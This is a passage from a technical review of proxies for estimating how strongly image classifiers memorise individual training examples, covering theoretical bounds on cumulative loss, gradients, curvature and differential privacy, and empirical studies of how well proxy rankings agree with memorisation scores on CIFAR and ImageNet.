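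| Training points | Leave-one-out error | Time until the error falls to 0.1 | Cumulative squared loss | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar pair, same label | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Isolated point | 1 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Similar pair, opposite labels | 1.9 | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| Isolated faint point | 1 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Similar faint pair, same label | 0.1 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 0 |

Final training loss is zero in every row, so it cannot rank the examples. Cumulative loss and learning speed both order the three ordinary cases correctly, but not once the faint points are included. The ordinary and faint isolated points have the same leave-one-out error, but their cumulative losses are 0.5 and 2.5. The misranking is worse for the faint pair, whose cumulative loss of 1.3 places it above the ordinary isolated point, even though the model would predict either member of the pair almost perfectly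 without training on it.

Adding up a point's remaining error, rather than its square, over the whole training run gives (K⁻¹y)ᵢ, the numerator of the leave-one-out formula. The denominator, (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, depends on the inputs and not on the labels, and it can't be read from a training log. The isolated point has a summed error of 1 and a denominator of 1, while the isolated faint point has 5 for both, so the formula gives 1 for each point. In this model, then, cumulative loss works well when the training points all have similar denominators and badly when they don't.

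*Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) gives a parallel result for one component of a neural network, a linear unit followed by batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each batch to a common mean and spread. If a batch contains one rare example and the network already classifies the others well, one training step changes the output on the rare example by an amount that is, to first order, proportional to that example's remaining error and its own entry in an adjusted kernel matrix. Two equally isolated examples would therefore take different times to fit if their entries differed.

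### What a bound can establish

For neural networks nobody has an equation as exact as the leave-one-out formula. The published theorems are inequalities, and the typical one has the form

memorisation score ≤ A × proxy + B

where A and B are the same for every example. If the right-hand side comes to 0.1 for some image, its score is at most 0.1, and it takes no further training to know that the network has not memorised it. If the right-hand side is 0.9, the score could be anything up to 0.9, including 0. If it is 4, the inequality is true but empty, because the difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1.

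An upper bound like this can rule out memorisation, but it can't show that memorisation is present or rank examples. An image with an upper bound of 0.3 may have a score of 0.3 while another with a bound of 0.9 has a score of 0. A measurement limits the score from both sides. The earlier estimate from 400 trained models put the score between 0.66 and 0.82, which excludes both 0 and 1. A theorem could match that only with a lower bound close to the upper one. Without such a lower bound, its usefulness depends on the constants, especially on whether B is well below 1.

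### Cumulative loss and learning time

Ravikumar and colleagues prove three inequalities in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, the paper that introduced cumulative sample loss. They assume that:

- the loss always lies between 0 and a ceiling L;
- the gradient changes smoothly as the weights change, at a rate of at most ρ;
- the gradient from a mini-batch equals the true gradient on average, and its variance has a fixed limit;
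- training is β-stable, meaning that deleting any one training example changes the loss on any input by at most β.

For averages over a group of examples, they then derive:

memorisation score ≤ κ × learning time + β/L

κ × learning time ≤ (cumulative loss − ξ) / L

memorisation score ≤ (cumulative loss − ξ + β) / L

Learning time here is the paper's own version, which sets a threshold τ on the input gradient. The constant κ combines τ, ρ and L with the step size, the limit on gradient noise, and the largest ratio between input gradients and weight gradients during training. The offset ξ brings cumulative loss into the right range. For cross-entropy, which has no upper bound, the same inequalities hold with L set to 1.

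The argument starts from the known result that gradient descent drives the gradient with respect to the weights towards zero. Pixels enter a network only through its first layer, so for a single image, the norm of the pixel gradient is at most the norm of the first layer's weights times the norm of the gradient with respect to those weights, divided by the norm of the image. The pixel gradients must therefore shrink as the weight gradients do, and Ravikumar and colleagues show that the average pixel gradient falls in proportion to 1/√T after T steps of size 1/√T. The bound is looser for faint images because their norms are small. The argument then brings in learning time through the total fall in loss that a run of a given length must produce.

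The theorems apply only to groups of examples. A group of ten images with an average memorisation score of 0.1 may consist of one fully memorised image and nine that score 0. Ravikumar and colleagues read the third inequality as a way to compare groups, where the group with lower cumulative loss is less memorised. They add that a straight-line relationship should appear if the bounds are tight, which only an experiment can establish.

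Working through the constants suggests that the bounds are not tight. The paper defines ξ as the average of the same sum of losses, moved forward by one step. The cumulative loss covers steps 0 to T − 1 and ξ covers steps 1 to T. Subtracting them cancels everything except the first loss and the last:

cumulative loss − ξ = initial loss − final loss

An untrained network spreads its probability roughly evenly over the classes, so on CIFAR-100 its cross-entropy loss is about ln 100, or 4.6, on every image. By the end of training the loss is close to 0, which makes the upper limit on the memorisation score about 4.6 for easy and hard images alike. A bounded loss doesn't help much. If the loss is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the image's label, it starts at 0.99 and the limit is 0.99 plus β.

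When they compare groups, Ravikumar and colleagues replace each group's own ξ with the smallest ξ of any group. The inequality still holds, and its right-hand side, the upper limit, now rises with cumulative loss. But a smaller ξ can only loosen this limit, which was already at or near the ceiling of 1. Under cross-entropy, no group of CIFAR-100 images gets a limit below 1.

The stability assumption causes another difficulty. The proof treats the memorisation score as the change in an example's loss when it is removed from the training set, divided by L. β-stability limits that change to β for every example, so the assumption alone implies that the score is at most β/L, without using learning time or cumulative loss. If the network fully memorises even one example, as it does the forest picture, β has to be about as large as L. Ravikumar and colleagues support the assumption with a 2016 proof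 by Hardt, Recht and Singer that stochastic gradient methods are stable, but they don't estimate β for their networks.

They also give a version that doesn't assume stability. It requires only that, on average, a network trained without an example has no higher loss on it than an untrained network. They call this a reasonable generalisation assumption, and it is for a whole dataset, but it can fail for mislabelled images. A network that confidently takes the forest picture for a road might give "forest" a probability of 0.001, which is a loss of 6.9, whereas random guessing gives a loss of 4.6.

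The kernel example shows the same thing. All five rows start with a squared loss of 1 and end with 0, so the limit on the change in loss is 1 in every row. The actual changes, which are the squares of the leave-one-out errors, are 0.01 for the two same-label pairs, 1 for the isolated points and 3.61 for the pair with opposite labels. The limit does not separate the same-label pairs from the isolated points, and the change exceeds it for the pair with opposite labels, where the generalisation assumption fails.

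The theorems give an argument linking slow learning to memorisation, but they don't rule out memorisation for any realistic group of images. The case for using cumulative loss as a proxy depends on its measured agreement with the memorisation score.

### Sample gradients and the opposite inequality

In a 2026 paper, Ravikumar and colleagues prove that memorisation and learning time each place an upper limit on the cumulative sample gradient, the sum of squared input gradients over training. The earlier paper's inequality runs in the opposite direction, with a proxy placing an upper limit on memorisation.

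If the gradient total is at most C times the memorisation score, then the score is at least the total divided by C, so a group with a large total must contain memorised examples. A small total doesn't show whether the group contains any. Using the inequality this way requires a value for C.

According to Ravikumar and colleagues, on average over a group, the gradient total is at most C₁ times the learning time plus C₂, and it is of the order of the memorisation score. The assumptions resemble the earlier ones (a bounded, smooth loss and β-stable training), but the first layer must also have no residual connection, a shortcut that adds a layer's input to its output.

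"Of the order of" must include a term that does not shrink with the memorisation score. A group of ordinary sunflowers that every network classifies correctly has an average score of 0, but an untrained network still has non-zero input gradients on those pictures, so their totals are above 0 and no multiple of the score can bound them. Adding a constant would repair the inequality, but a group's total would then be evidence of memorisation only if it exceeded that constant.

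Together, the two papers bound the memorisation score from below by the gradient total and from above by the cumulative loss. In practice these bounds exclude very little, because the upper bound is near or above 1 and the lower bound depends on constants without published values.

### Curvature and privacy

Garg and colleagues used only experiments to support input loss curvature as a proxy for memorisation. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024) supplied the theory in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, which connects curvature to the memorisation score and to differential privacy. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or deleting one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A small ε means the finished network reveals little about any single example.

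Their theorem on privacy and memorisation is the strongest result of the group, and its proof takes a few lines. Let p be the probability that the network gets example i right after training on it, and q the probability without it. Privacy requires p ≤ e^ε q, so q is at least e^(−ε) p. The memorisation score is p − q, which is therefore at most (1 − e^(−ε)) p, and since p cannot exceed 1,

memorisation score ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)

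This bound holds for every example and has no unknown constants. With ε = 0.1 no score can exceed 0.095, and with ε = 1 none can exceed 0.63. At ε = 5 the limit is 0.993, which rules out almost nothing. Ordinary training doesn't provide an ε. Private training has to limit each example's gradient and add noise, which usually lowers accuracy.

Ravikumar and colleagues tested the limit on the 500 CIFAR-100 images with the highest scores in Feldman and Zhang's data. They trained 240 private networks, 40 for each of six values of ε between 1 and 50, and left a random half of the 500 images out of each network's training set. Average memorisation rose with ε and stayed well below the limit. However, five of the six values were 10 or more, where the limit is above 0.9999, so only the networks with ε = 1 provided a meaningful test.

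The theorem on curvature needs many more assumptions. The loss must lie between 0 and L, and its curvature must not change too abruptly from one input to a nearby one. Deleting one example may change the average loss on new data by at most β. The average loss on training data and on new data may differ by at most γ, and the loss on new data must be within Δ of the best achievable. Finally, the training set must contain another example that is a small offset α away from example i. With m training examples, the result, which holds with high probability, is

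memorisation score of i ≤ (curvature at i)/L + B

B = [ρ × E‖α‖³/6 + mβ + (4m − 1)γ + 2(m − 1)Δ] / L

where ρ is the limit on how fast the curvature changes and E‖α‖³ is the average cubed length of the offset.

The factors of m appear because the assumptions limit the change in an average over m losses, and a single loss can change m times as much as the average. The rest of the proof uses a second-order expansion of the loss around example i to relate the losses at example i and its neighbour. The first-order terms average out to zero, which leaves the curvature.

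For CIFAR-100, m is 50,000. If average training and test losses differ by a tenth of L, the γ term alone adds 20,000 to the upper limit on a memorisation score that can't exceed 1. Better generalisation wouldn't make the limit useful, because the proof sets γ to at least 2L/m, which alone makes B about 8. B is the same for every example, so Ravikumar and colleagues emphasise that the limit is linear in curvature and leave its tightness to experiments. They sorted images into 50 bins by memorisation score, plotted the highest curvature in each bin, and fitted the slope and offset to the data. The points followed a line except at the extremes, which supports a linear trend but doesn't test the inequality, because its constants came from the fit.

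The curvature in the theorem also differs from the one that researchers compute as a proxy:

- The theorem uses a network trained without example i. Obtaining one for every image is the expense that proxies are meant to avoid. Garg and colleagues use a single network that trained on all the images.
- The theorem uses the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues at the end of training, and the proxy uses the sum of their squares, averaged over epochs.

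The requirement for a similar training example is also awkward because it is hardest to meet for the isolated images that networks are most likely to memorise. Ravikumar and colleagues respond that the offset has no fixed maximum size, so another image of the same class may be enough, though this makes the first term in B larger.

Their remaining theorem uses privacy to bound curvature, which averaged over examples is at most L(m + 1)(1 − e^(−ε)) plus terms in γ, Δ and α like those above. In the proof, they show that private training is stable with β = L(1 − e^(−ε)), which improves on an earlier value of L(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1 the earlier value was 1.72L, more than the loss can ever change, and the new one is 0.63L. To check the theorem, they trained ten networks at each ε from 5 to 100 in steps of 5 and found that a fitted curve closely matched the results. Over that range 1 − e^(−ε) only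 rises from 0.993 to 1, so the curve's shape comes almost entirely from a separate formula for how L varies with ε, which has three fitted constants.

Bathula's *On the Geometry of Memorization* gives reason to doubt that the amount of curvature is the right quantity to measure. Bathula studied the curvature of a network's internal representations, not of its loss, so the result bears on the proxy only by analogy. Fitting labels that vary rapidly between nearby inputs forces large second-order variation, but networks trained on meaningful labels also had large variation. It was smooth and spread out with meaningful labels, and concentrated in a few sharp spikes with random labels. If loss curvature behaves similarly, memorisation would require high curvature, but high curvature would not imply memorisation. An upper bound on the memorisation score could also show only that memorisation requires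 high curvature. Researchers have since applied the curvature idea to image generators, as in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026).

### Proxies without a theorem

Influence functions directly estimate the effect of deleting an example. They use second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights to estimate how the final weights would change if the example counted less in training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* includes them among the ways to estimate memorisation. The theory behind influence functions assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped around the trained weights. Ravikumar and colleagues point out that deep networks don't meet this condition, and they present not needing it as an advantage of their own theorem.

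The theorem on cumulative loss does not extend to mean confidence. The loss −ln p is never smaller than 1 − p, so an upper limit in terms of loss does not imply one in terms of confidence. Forgetting counts are uninformative in the kernel example. Every prediction has the correct sign from the start and keeps it, so the count is 0 in all five rows, as is the number of wrong answers. Forgetting depends on mini-batch noise and interference between examples, which that model leaves out.

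The link between prediction depth and memorisation appears to be an empirical observation, not a theorem. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur supported it with experiments, but some of their images, such as the ostriches, had a low training depth and poor held-out predictions. A bound that guaranteed a low memorisation score whenever training depth was low would be false for these images, unless its constants were so large that it excluded nothing.

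## Studies of how well the rankings agree

The published bounds are too loose to show that any proxy ranks real images correctly, so researchers have tested the proxies directly. They rate every image in a training set with both the proxy and a reference score computed from hundreds or thousands of models, then measure how well the two sets of scores agree. As the reference, some studies use the C-score, which averages held-out accuracy over several training-set sizes, and others use the memorisation score. Studies also use different measures of agreement, and some are much easier to satisfy than others.

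### Agreement with the C-score

Jiang and colleagues compared proxies with the C-scores they had estimated for CIFAR-10 from 18,000 models. Two separate halves of those models gave almost identical rankings, so nearly all the disagreement comes from the proxies. Mean confidence agreed best, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.9. Maximum confidence, entropy and forgetting counts agreed slightly less well, and forgetting counts needed more epochs to reach their best agreement.

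Jiang and colleagues recalculated the correlation after each epoch, using the average confidence up to that point, and 0.9 is the highest value they got. A user who has no C-scores can't tell which epoch gives the highest correlation, so agreement in ordinary use is probably a little lower.

They also tested a more obvious kind of proxy, based on how similar an image is to others in the training set. If networks generalise to an image because the training set contains similar ones, counting its close neighbours should predict its C-score without any training. They tried four versions on the raw pixels. One counted all neighbours, one counted only those with the same label, one subtracted neighbours with other labels, and the last used a standard outlier detector. All four predicted the C-score poorly. The best correlation was 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on CIFAR-100, and the version that ignored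 labels had a slightly negative correlation on both. The pixel-based rankings mostly reflected low-level features such as strong silhouettes.

Distances between the network's representations of the images, taken from its second-to-last layer, worked better than distances between raw pixels. The outlier detector had done best on pixels, but here the best version was the one that raised an image's score for neighbours with the same label and lowered it for neighbours with other labels. It still agreed with the C-score long after training had converged. This fits the explanation that similar images help each other during training, as long as similarity is measured between the network's representations and not between pixels. It also explains why nobody has found a good proxy that compares pixels and skips training.

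A proxy that correlates highly with the C-score may not correlate as highly with the memorisation score. Jiang and colleagues found that the single training-set size that best reproduces the C-score's ranking is about 10% of the data for MNIST, 30% for CIFAR-10 and 40% or 50% for CIFAR-100. Memorisation scores usually come from models trained on 70%. At that size, models classify a large share of CIFAR-10 images correctly almost every time, so the accuracies for those images are nearly the same. The C-score can still separate them, because some need less data than others. Ordering easy images well therefore raises a proxy's correlation with the C-score much more than its correlation with the memorisation score.

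### Agreement with the memorisation score

Zhao and Triantafillou made the most direct comparison, testing six proxies against the memorisation score in two set-ups. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs on unaltered images, and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 150 epochs with random cropping and mirroring. Mean confidence falls as memorisation rises, so its Spearman correlations with the memorisation score were negative, at −0.80 and −0.91 respectively. The table shows absolute values because only the strength of the correlation matters here.

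| Proxy | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Maximum confidence | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Entropy | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Binary accuracy | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Input loss curvature | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Holdout retraining | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Mean confidence comes first in both columns and is also among the fastest to compute. Curvature takes 12 to 30 times as long and agreed less well both times, so on this evidence there is no reason to use it. Holdout retraining agreed least overall, though it is the only one of the six that needs no training log.

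The large change for binary accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.89, is probably due to ties. The share of correct predictions can take only 31 values over 30 epochs, so thousands of images tie, whereas it can take 151 values over 150 epochs.

It is harder to say why almost every proxy did worse on CIFAR-10, because Zhao and Triantafillou changed the dataset, network, training length and augmentation together. Noise in the reference scores is unlikely to be the main reason. Zhao and Triantafillou's percentages imply that computing the CIFAR-10 memorisation scores took as long as about 950 training runs, and Jiang and colleagues needed only 512 models at one subset size for a fairly stable ranking.

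Ties in the reference are a better candidate. Spearman correlation gives tied images the average of their ranks. If a share f of the images tie in the reference, and the proxy puts them in some arbitrary order, then even a proxy that gets everything else right can only reach

best possible correlation = √(1 − f³)

If half of the images had a score of exactly 0, the limit would be 0.94. If 70% did, it would be 0.81, barely above what mean confidence achieved. CIFAR-10 is the easier dataset and has more images that every model gets right, so ties alone may lower a proxy's result there by several points. This explanation remains a guess without the share of tied scores.

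### Cumulative loss and gradients

Ravikumar and colleagues compared cumulative sample loss with the memorisation scores that Feldman and Zhang published for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They report two measures of agreement, neither of which is Spearman correlation.

The first is Pearson correlation, the ordinary correlation between the values themselves. It measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so it penalises a proxy whose order is right but whose values follow a curve. The second is cosine similarity, which Garg and colleagues had earlier used to validate input loss curvature. For two lists of scores a and b, it is

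Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the averages first, and this makes it a poor test for scores that are all positive. Suppose that the memorisation scores of a group of images run evenly from 0.8 to 1. A useless proxy that gives every image the same value would have a cosine similarity of 0.998 with them. Ravikumar and colleagues' own results contain an example of the problem. With a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-100, cumulative loss reached a cosine similarity of 1.00 on the 5,000 most memorised images, but only 0.61 on the whole training set. The Pearson correlations are more informative:

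| Proxy | CIFAR-100, all images | CIFAR-100, 5,000 most memorised | ImageNet, all images | ImageNet, 50,000 most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sample loss | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Loss sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Forgetting count | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Input loss curvature | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Final loss | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Loss sensitivity is the average size of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels, an older relative of the cumulative sample gradient.

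Cumulative loss has the highest correlation in every column, but it is still far from a replacement for the memorisation score. A straight-line fit on cumulative loss accounts for 62% of the variation in memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 and 41% on ImageNet (the squared correlations).

The other proxies rank differently on the two datasets. Loss sensitivity and the forgetting count are almost as good as cumulative loss on CIFAR-100 but close to useless on ImageNet, while final loss improves from 0.17 on CIFAR-100 to 0.50 on ImageNet. A likely reason is that networks fit nearly all of CIFAR-100 but leave many ImageNet training images misclassified. Final losses on ImageNet therefore still differ between images, while images that the network never learns have no forgetting events. A proxy that does well on CIFAR-100, where most of the testing has happened, may not do well elsewhere.

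Ravikumar and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which network produced their CIFAR-100 figures. Their main text describes it as a small Inception model and reports a cosine similarity of 0.87 for cumulative loss. Their appendix gives 0.70 for Inception on the same data and attributes the main result to ResNet-18. If the appendix is right, changing the network from ResNet-18 to Inception lowered the similarity by 0.17.

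They also plot the average memorisation score against average cumulative loss, and the points fall close to a straight line on both datasets. This result is much weaker than it looks, because they sorted the images into bins and averaged within each bin, which removes the scatter between individual images. A proxy can give a nearly perfect line for averages of hundreds of images and still be badly wrong about many of them. The plots can help show whether one large group is more memorised than another, but they are of little use for judging a single image.

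In 2026 the same group (Ravikumar and colleagues) tested the cumulative sample gradient on the same two datasets against the same published scores. The Pearson correlations were 0.72 on CIFAR-100 and 0.52 on ImageNet, both lower than for cumulative loss. They also tried a hybrid that uses the gradients only to decide when to stop training and adds up the loss until then. It reached 0.77 and 0.62, almost matching cumulative loss with 10% to 30% of the computation. Stopping early lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 74.9% to 63.1%.

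The comparison included TracIn, which estimates an example's influence from gradients at saved checkpoints. It took 26 times as much computation as cumulative loss, correlated at 0.71 on CIFAR-100, and was too slow for ImageNet.

### A check against the original definition

All of these studies treat the subset estimator as the truth, although it is a shortcut that leaves out a large part of the training set at once. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* instead computed scores directly from the definition for 150 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images. The study trained one network on the full dataset and, for each image, another network without it, and took the difference in the probability the two networks gave the image's label. It compared these direct scores with estimates from 250 networks trained on random halves of the data.

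The Spearman correlation was 0.71 and the Pearson correlation 0.76. These are low for correlations between a quantity and its own estimate, probably mostly because of the direct scores. With only one network per missing image, an image that models get right half the time may be scored as fully memorised or not memorised at all, depending on chance. Using only half the data also moves the estimates away from the original definition.

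Several scores that take little compute agreed much less well with the direct scores, including distances in the network's representation and the size of the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. The researchers' own proxy, a version of learning speed, also agreed only moderately with the direct scores. It agreed much better with the subset estimator, with a Spearman correlation of 0.83.

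The researchers argue that because the estimator tracks the direct score and their proxy tracks the estimator, they can have more confidence in the proxy. Correlations don't pass along a chain that easily. If A and B correlate at 0.71 and B and C at 0.83, the correlation between A and C can be as low as

0.71 × 0.83 − √((1 − 0.71²) × (1 − 0.83²)) = 0.20

The true figure is probably much higher, but the chain of correlations doesn't prove it. Likewise, a proxy that correlates at 0.9 with the C-score still needs to be tested against the memorisation score.

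### Whether a second run gives the same ranking

A proxy computed from one training run depends partly on random choices in that run, such as the starting weights and the order of the mini-batches. Repeating the run with different random choices shows how much they affect the ranking, and that variation limits how well the proxy can agree with any other measure.

Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events on CIFAR-10 in ten runs with different random seeds. Counts from any two runs had an average Pearson correlation of 0.892. When they split the ten runs into two sets of five and added up the counts in each, the two totals correlated at 0.976. Independent noise would produce this improvement. If single runs correlate at r, totals over k runs should correlate at

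kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For r = 0.892 and k = 5 this gives 0.976, exactly as measured.

By the same reasoning, forgetting counts from a single run should correlate at √0.892, or 0.94, with the average over an unlimited number of runs. Their expected correlation with a reference computed from other models would be no higher than that, even if forgetting and memorisation were the same thing. Averaging the counts over five runs would raise this limit to 0.99.

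Two proxies computed from the same log can also rank examples differently. Toneva and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of only 0.56 between an image's forgetting count and when the network first learned it. Many images that networks forget repeatedly are among the first they learn.

Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) studied repeatability more closely in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*. They trained 40 copies of a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and computed eight scores from each, including average loss, binary accuracy, forgetting counts and the point in training after which the network always classifies the image correctly. They then measured how far an image moves in the ranking when the whole measurement is repeated.

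Even after averaging over five runs, the typical image moved in the ranking by 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places on CIFAR-10. The 95% intervals for the change reached 10% to 40% of the dataset, so a few images moved by as much as 20,000 places. When Kwok and colleagues used the scores to split the images into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% of the images switched halves between one set of five runs and the next.

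These figures are consistent with the high correlations that Toneva and colleagues found. If the changes in rank followed a bell curve with a median size of 5% of the dataset, or 2,500 places, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings would still be about 0.97.

The scores of difficult images, which matter most for memorisation, varied more between runs than those of easy images, which mostly changed little. Toneva and colleagues had found a similar pattern across 100 seeds, with tight confidence intervals for the least forgotten images.

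Extra runs are the obvious remedy, and they take little compute compared with the reference. Five runs of the ResNet-18 that Zhao and Triantafillou used, recording mean confidence in each, would take around 40 minutes. Combining several proxies is less useful. Kwok and colleagues combined their scores into one and found that its ranking was about as unstable as the rankings from the individual scores were on average.

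### Agreement among the proxies

Kwok and colleagues also compared the scores with one another, averaged over the 40 runs, and added two scores published by Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot: holdout retraining and a measure of agreement between different models. Nearly every pair correlated strongly, and the lowest Spearman correlation was above 0.6. A single shared statistical component accounted for about 85% of the variation in all the scores, and each score contributed almost equally to it.

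Kwok and colleagues point out that even unrelated difficulty scores are somewhat similar, so a new proxy's correlation with another score has to be quite high to exceed that baseline. The correlations of 0.62 to 0.70 that holdout retraining and curvature achieved with the memorisation score may therefore reflect little more than which images are generally hard.

Agreement between proxies is also poor evidence that they measure memorisation. Kwok and colleagues scored only images that the networks had trained on, so the component the scores share describes how difficult an image is to learn. They suggest that a second component may describe how difficult an image is when it is held out. In a network that fits every training image, this held-out difficulty separates memorised images from the rest. Kwok and colleagues take the strong correlations as support for replacing scores that need a lot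 of computation, such as Feldman and Zhang's, with ones that need little, but justifying that requires the direct comparisons with the memorisation score.

Scores from the same run can also agree because both reflect that run's random variation as well as the properties of the image. Average loss and binary accuracy correlated more strongly within a single run than when each was averaged over 40 runs. The same was true of forgetting counts and the point of final learning.

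### Different networks and optimisers

C-scores from different convolutional networks match closely, so overall, a ranking from one network can mostly be used for another. The ranking is less reliable for individual images.

Kwok and colleagues trained 20 copies of each of several networks, including a wider ResNet, a deeper one, and narrow and shallow versions of VGG. For every image, they tested whether its average score differed between two networks by more than the variation between runs could explain. Many images showed significant differences, and only a minority had scores that didn't depend on the network. Switching between ResNet and VGG affected scores more than adding layers to a ResNet did. Network size explained little of the difference, since some pairs of similar size also differed a lot.

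The differences were regular enough for a simple classifier to identify the network. Kwok and colleagues fitted one to the scores from 20 runs, using only the eight images whose scores depended most on the architecture. For most kinds of score, it distinguished VGG-16 from ResNet-20 without error in 20 new runs. A classifier using the eight least sensitive images did no better than chance. The sensitive images looked harder, so a proxy computed on a different network is most likely to mislead about the images that are candidates for memorisation. The memorisation score also depends on the network, so some of these differences may be real differences in what each network memorises.

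The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects how much learning speed varies with C-score. Jiang and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10 images by C-score and followed each group's accuracy during training. With stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate that dropped in stages, the groups' accuracies were far apart, and early in the run the network barely learned the images with the lowest C-scores. With Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, the groups learned at more similar speeds. Adam converged sooner but reached a test accuracy of 92.97%, against 95.14% for gradient descent.

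They did not report how well the proxies did with Adam. The results would probably be worse, because when images differ less in learning speed, the same amount of noise reorders more of them. This could matter for transformers, which researchers usually train with Adam or a variant of it. The correlations from all of these groups come from convolutional networks, so they don't show that 0.9 would carry over to a vision transformer.

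### What one correlation hides

People usually compute a proxy to find the most memorised images and check them for wrong labels or private data. A Spearman correlation over the whole dataset barely depends on how these images are ordered among themselves. If a proxy ranked all 50,000 images perfectly, except that it shuffled the 5,000 most memorised ones at random, its expected correlation would be 0.999. In general, shuffling a block of consecutively ranked images that makes up a share f of the dataset lowers the expected correlation by f³, which is 0.001 for the most memorised tenth and 0.34 for the easiest 70%. The order of the easy images, which hardly anybody needs, therefore affects the correlation hundreds of times as much.

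A correlation near 0.9 can also come from very rough sorting. A proxy that put each image in the correct third of the dataset (easy, middling or hard) but ordered the images within each third at random would have a Spearman correlation of 1 − 1/9, or 0.89, just below the 0.91 of mean confidence on CIFAR-100. Its 5,000 highest-ranked images would be a random draw from the hardest 16,667, so only about 30% of them would belong to the true top 5,000. If the two scores instead followed a joint normal distribution with the same correlation, the overlap would be about 70%. A user can't tell from the correlation alone which of these cases applies.

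Ravikumar and colleagues report that cumulative loss and curvature correlate less well with memorisation among the most memorised images. On CIFAR-100, the Pearson correlation for cumulative loss falls from 0.79 for all images to 0.40 for the top 5,000. On ImageNet, it falls from 0.64 to 0.21 for the top 50,000. For curvature, the correlation on these subsets drops to 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.05 on ImageNet. Cosine similarity for cumulative loss rises instead, from 0.87 to 0.93 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.79 to 0.94 on ImageNet.

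Part of the fall is a predictable effect of looking at a narrow range. Highly memorised images have similar scores, so the same amount of error blurs their order more. If a proxy follows a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, and the scores in the selected group spread k times as widely as those in the whole dataset, a correlation of r becomes

rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

With r = 0.79 and k = 1/3, this is 0.39, and with r = 0.64 and k = 1/4, it is 0.20. Both are close to what Ravikumar and colleagues measured, so cumulative loss may be as accurate for highly memorised images as for the others. That helps to explain the drop, but the ranking within the top group is still weak. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in memorisation scores among ImageNet's top 50,000 images.

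A correlation computed within the 5,000 most memorised images can't show whether a proxy would find those images, because the memorisation score has already selected them. The natural test is to count how many of them also appear in the proxy's own top 5,000. Feldman and Zhang's published scores make that count easy for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but the comparisons by Zhao and Triantafillou and by Ravikumar and colleagues give correlations instead.

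## Series of models of growing size

The comparisons so far fix the network and ask how well a proxy orders the images. Proxies could also be used to compare networks, for example to find out whether larger classifiers memorise more. They would save a lot of compute there, since every size needs its own batch of several hundred models. But a proxy can agree well with the memorisation score at every size and still be wrong about the difference between sizes, as this made-up example shows:

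| Image | Score, small network | Score, large network | Proxy, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The proxy orders the five images correctly for both networks, so its Spearman correlation with the memorisation score is 1 for each. But its values are the same for both networks, so a user would wrongly conclude that network size makes no difference. The memorisation score of image C falls by two-thirds, and that of image D rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

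Lukasik and colleagues found something close to this in real networks when they measured memorisation scores over several series of image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used ResNets with 8, 14, 20, 32, 44, 56 and 110 layers. On Tiny ImageNet they used ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and five sizes of MobileNet, a compact network family, and on ImageNet they used only MobileNets. They also varied width, the number of channels in each layer, by widening a ResNet-32 by a factor of up to 128.

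At 400 models per setting, the seven depths on CIFAR-100 alone required 2,800 networks. The study used its fixed compute to cover many settings with noisier scores rather than a few with precise ones.

### The average score and the accuracy gap

Feldman's result that the average memorisation score nearly equals the gap between training and test accuracy follows from the definition, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages:

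average score = average in-sample accuracy − average held-out accuracy

In-sample accuracy, averaged over all the training images, is a typical network's training accuracy. Held-out accuracy, averaged over the same images, is close to test accuracy, because a network trained without an image has no more information about it than about a test image from the same source. With the subset method, both accuracies are for networks trained on 70% of the data.

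Lukasik and colleagues report these accuracies on CIFAR-100, to which the last column adds the gap:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-14 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-44 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-56 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

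From ResNet-8 to ResNet-32, training accuracy rises by 0.32 and test accuracy by 0.12, so the gap between them triples. From ResNet-44 onwards, training accuracy is at its ceiling but test accuracy still improves a little, so the gap shrinks.

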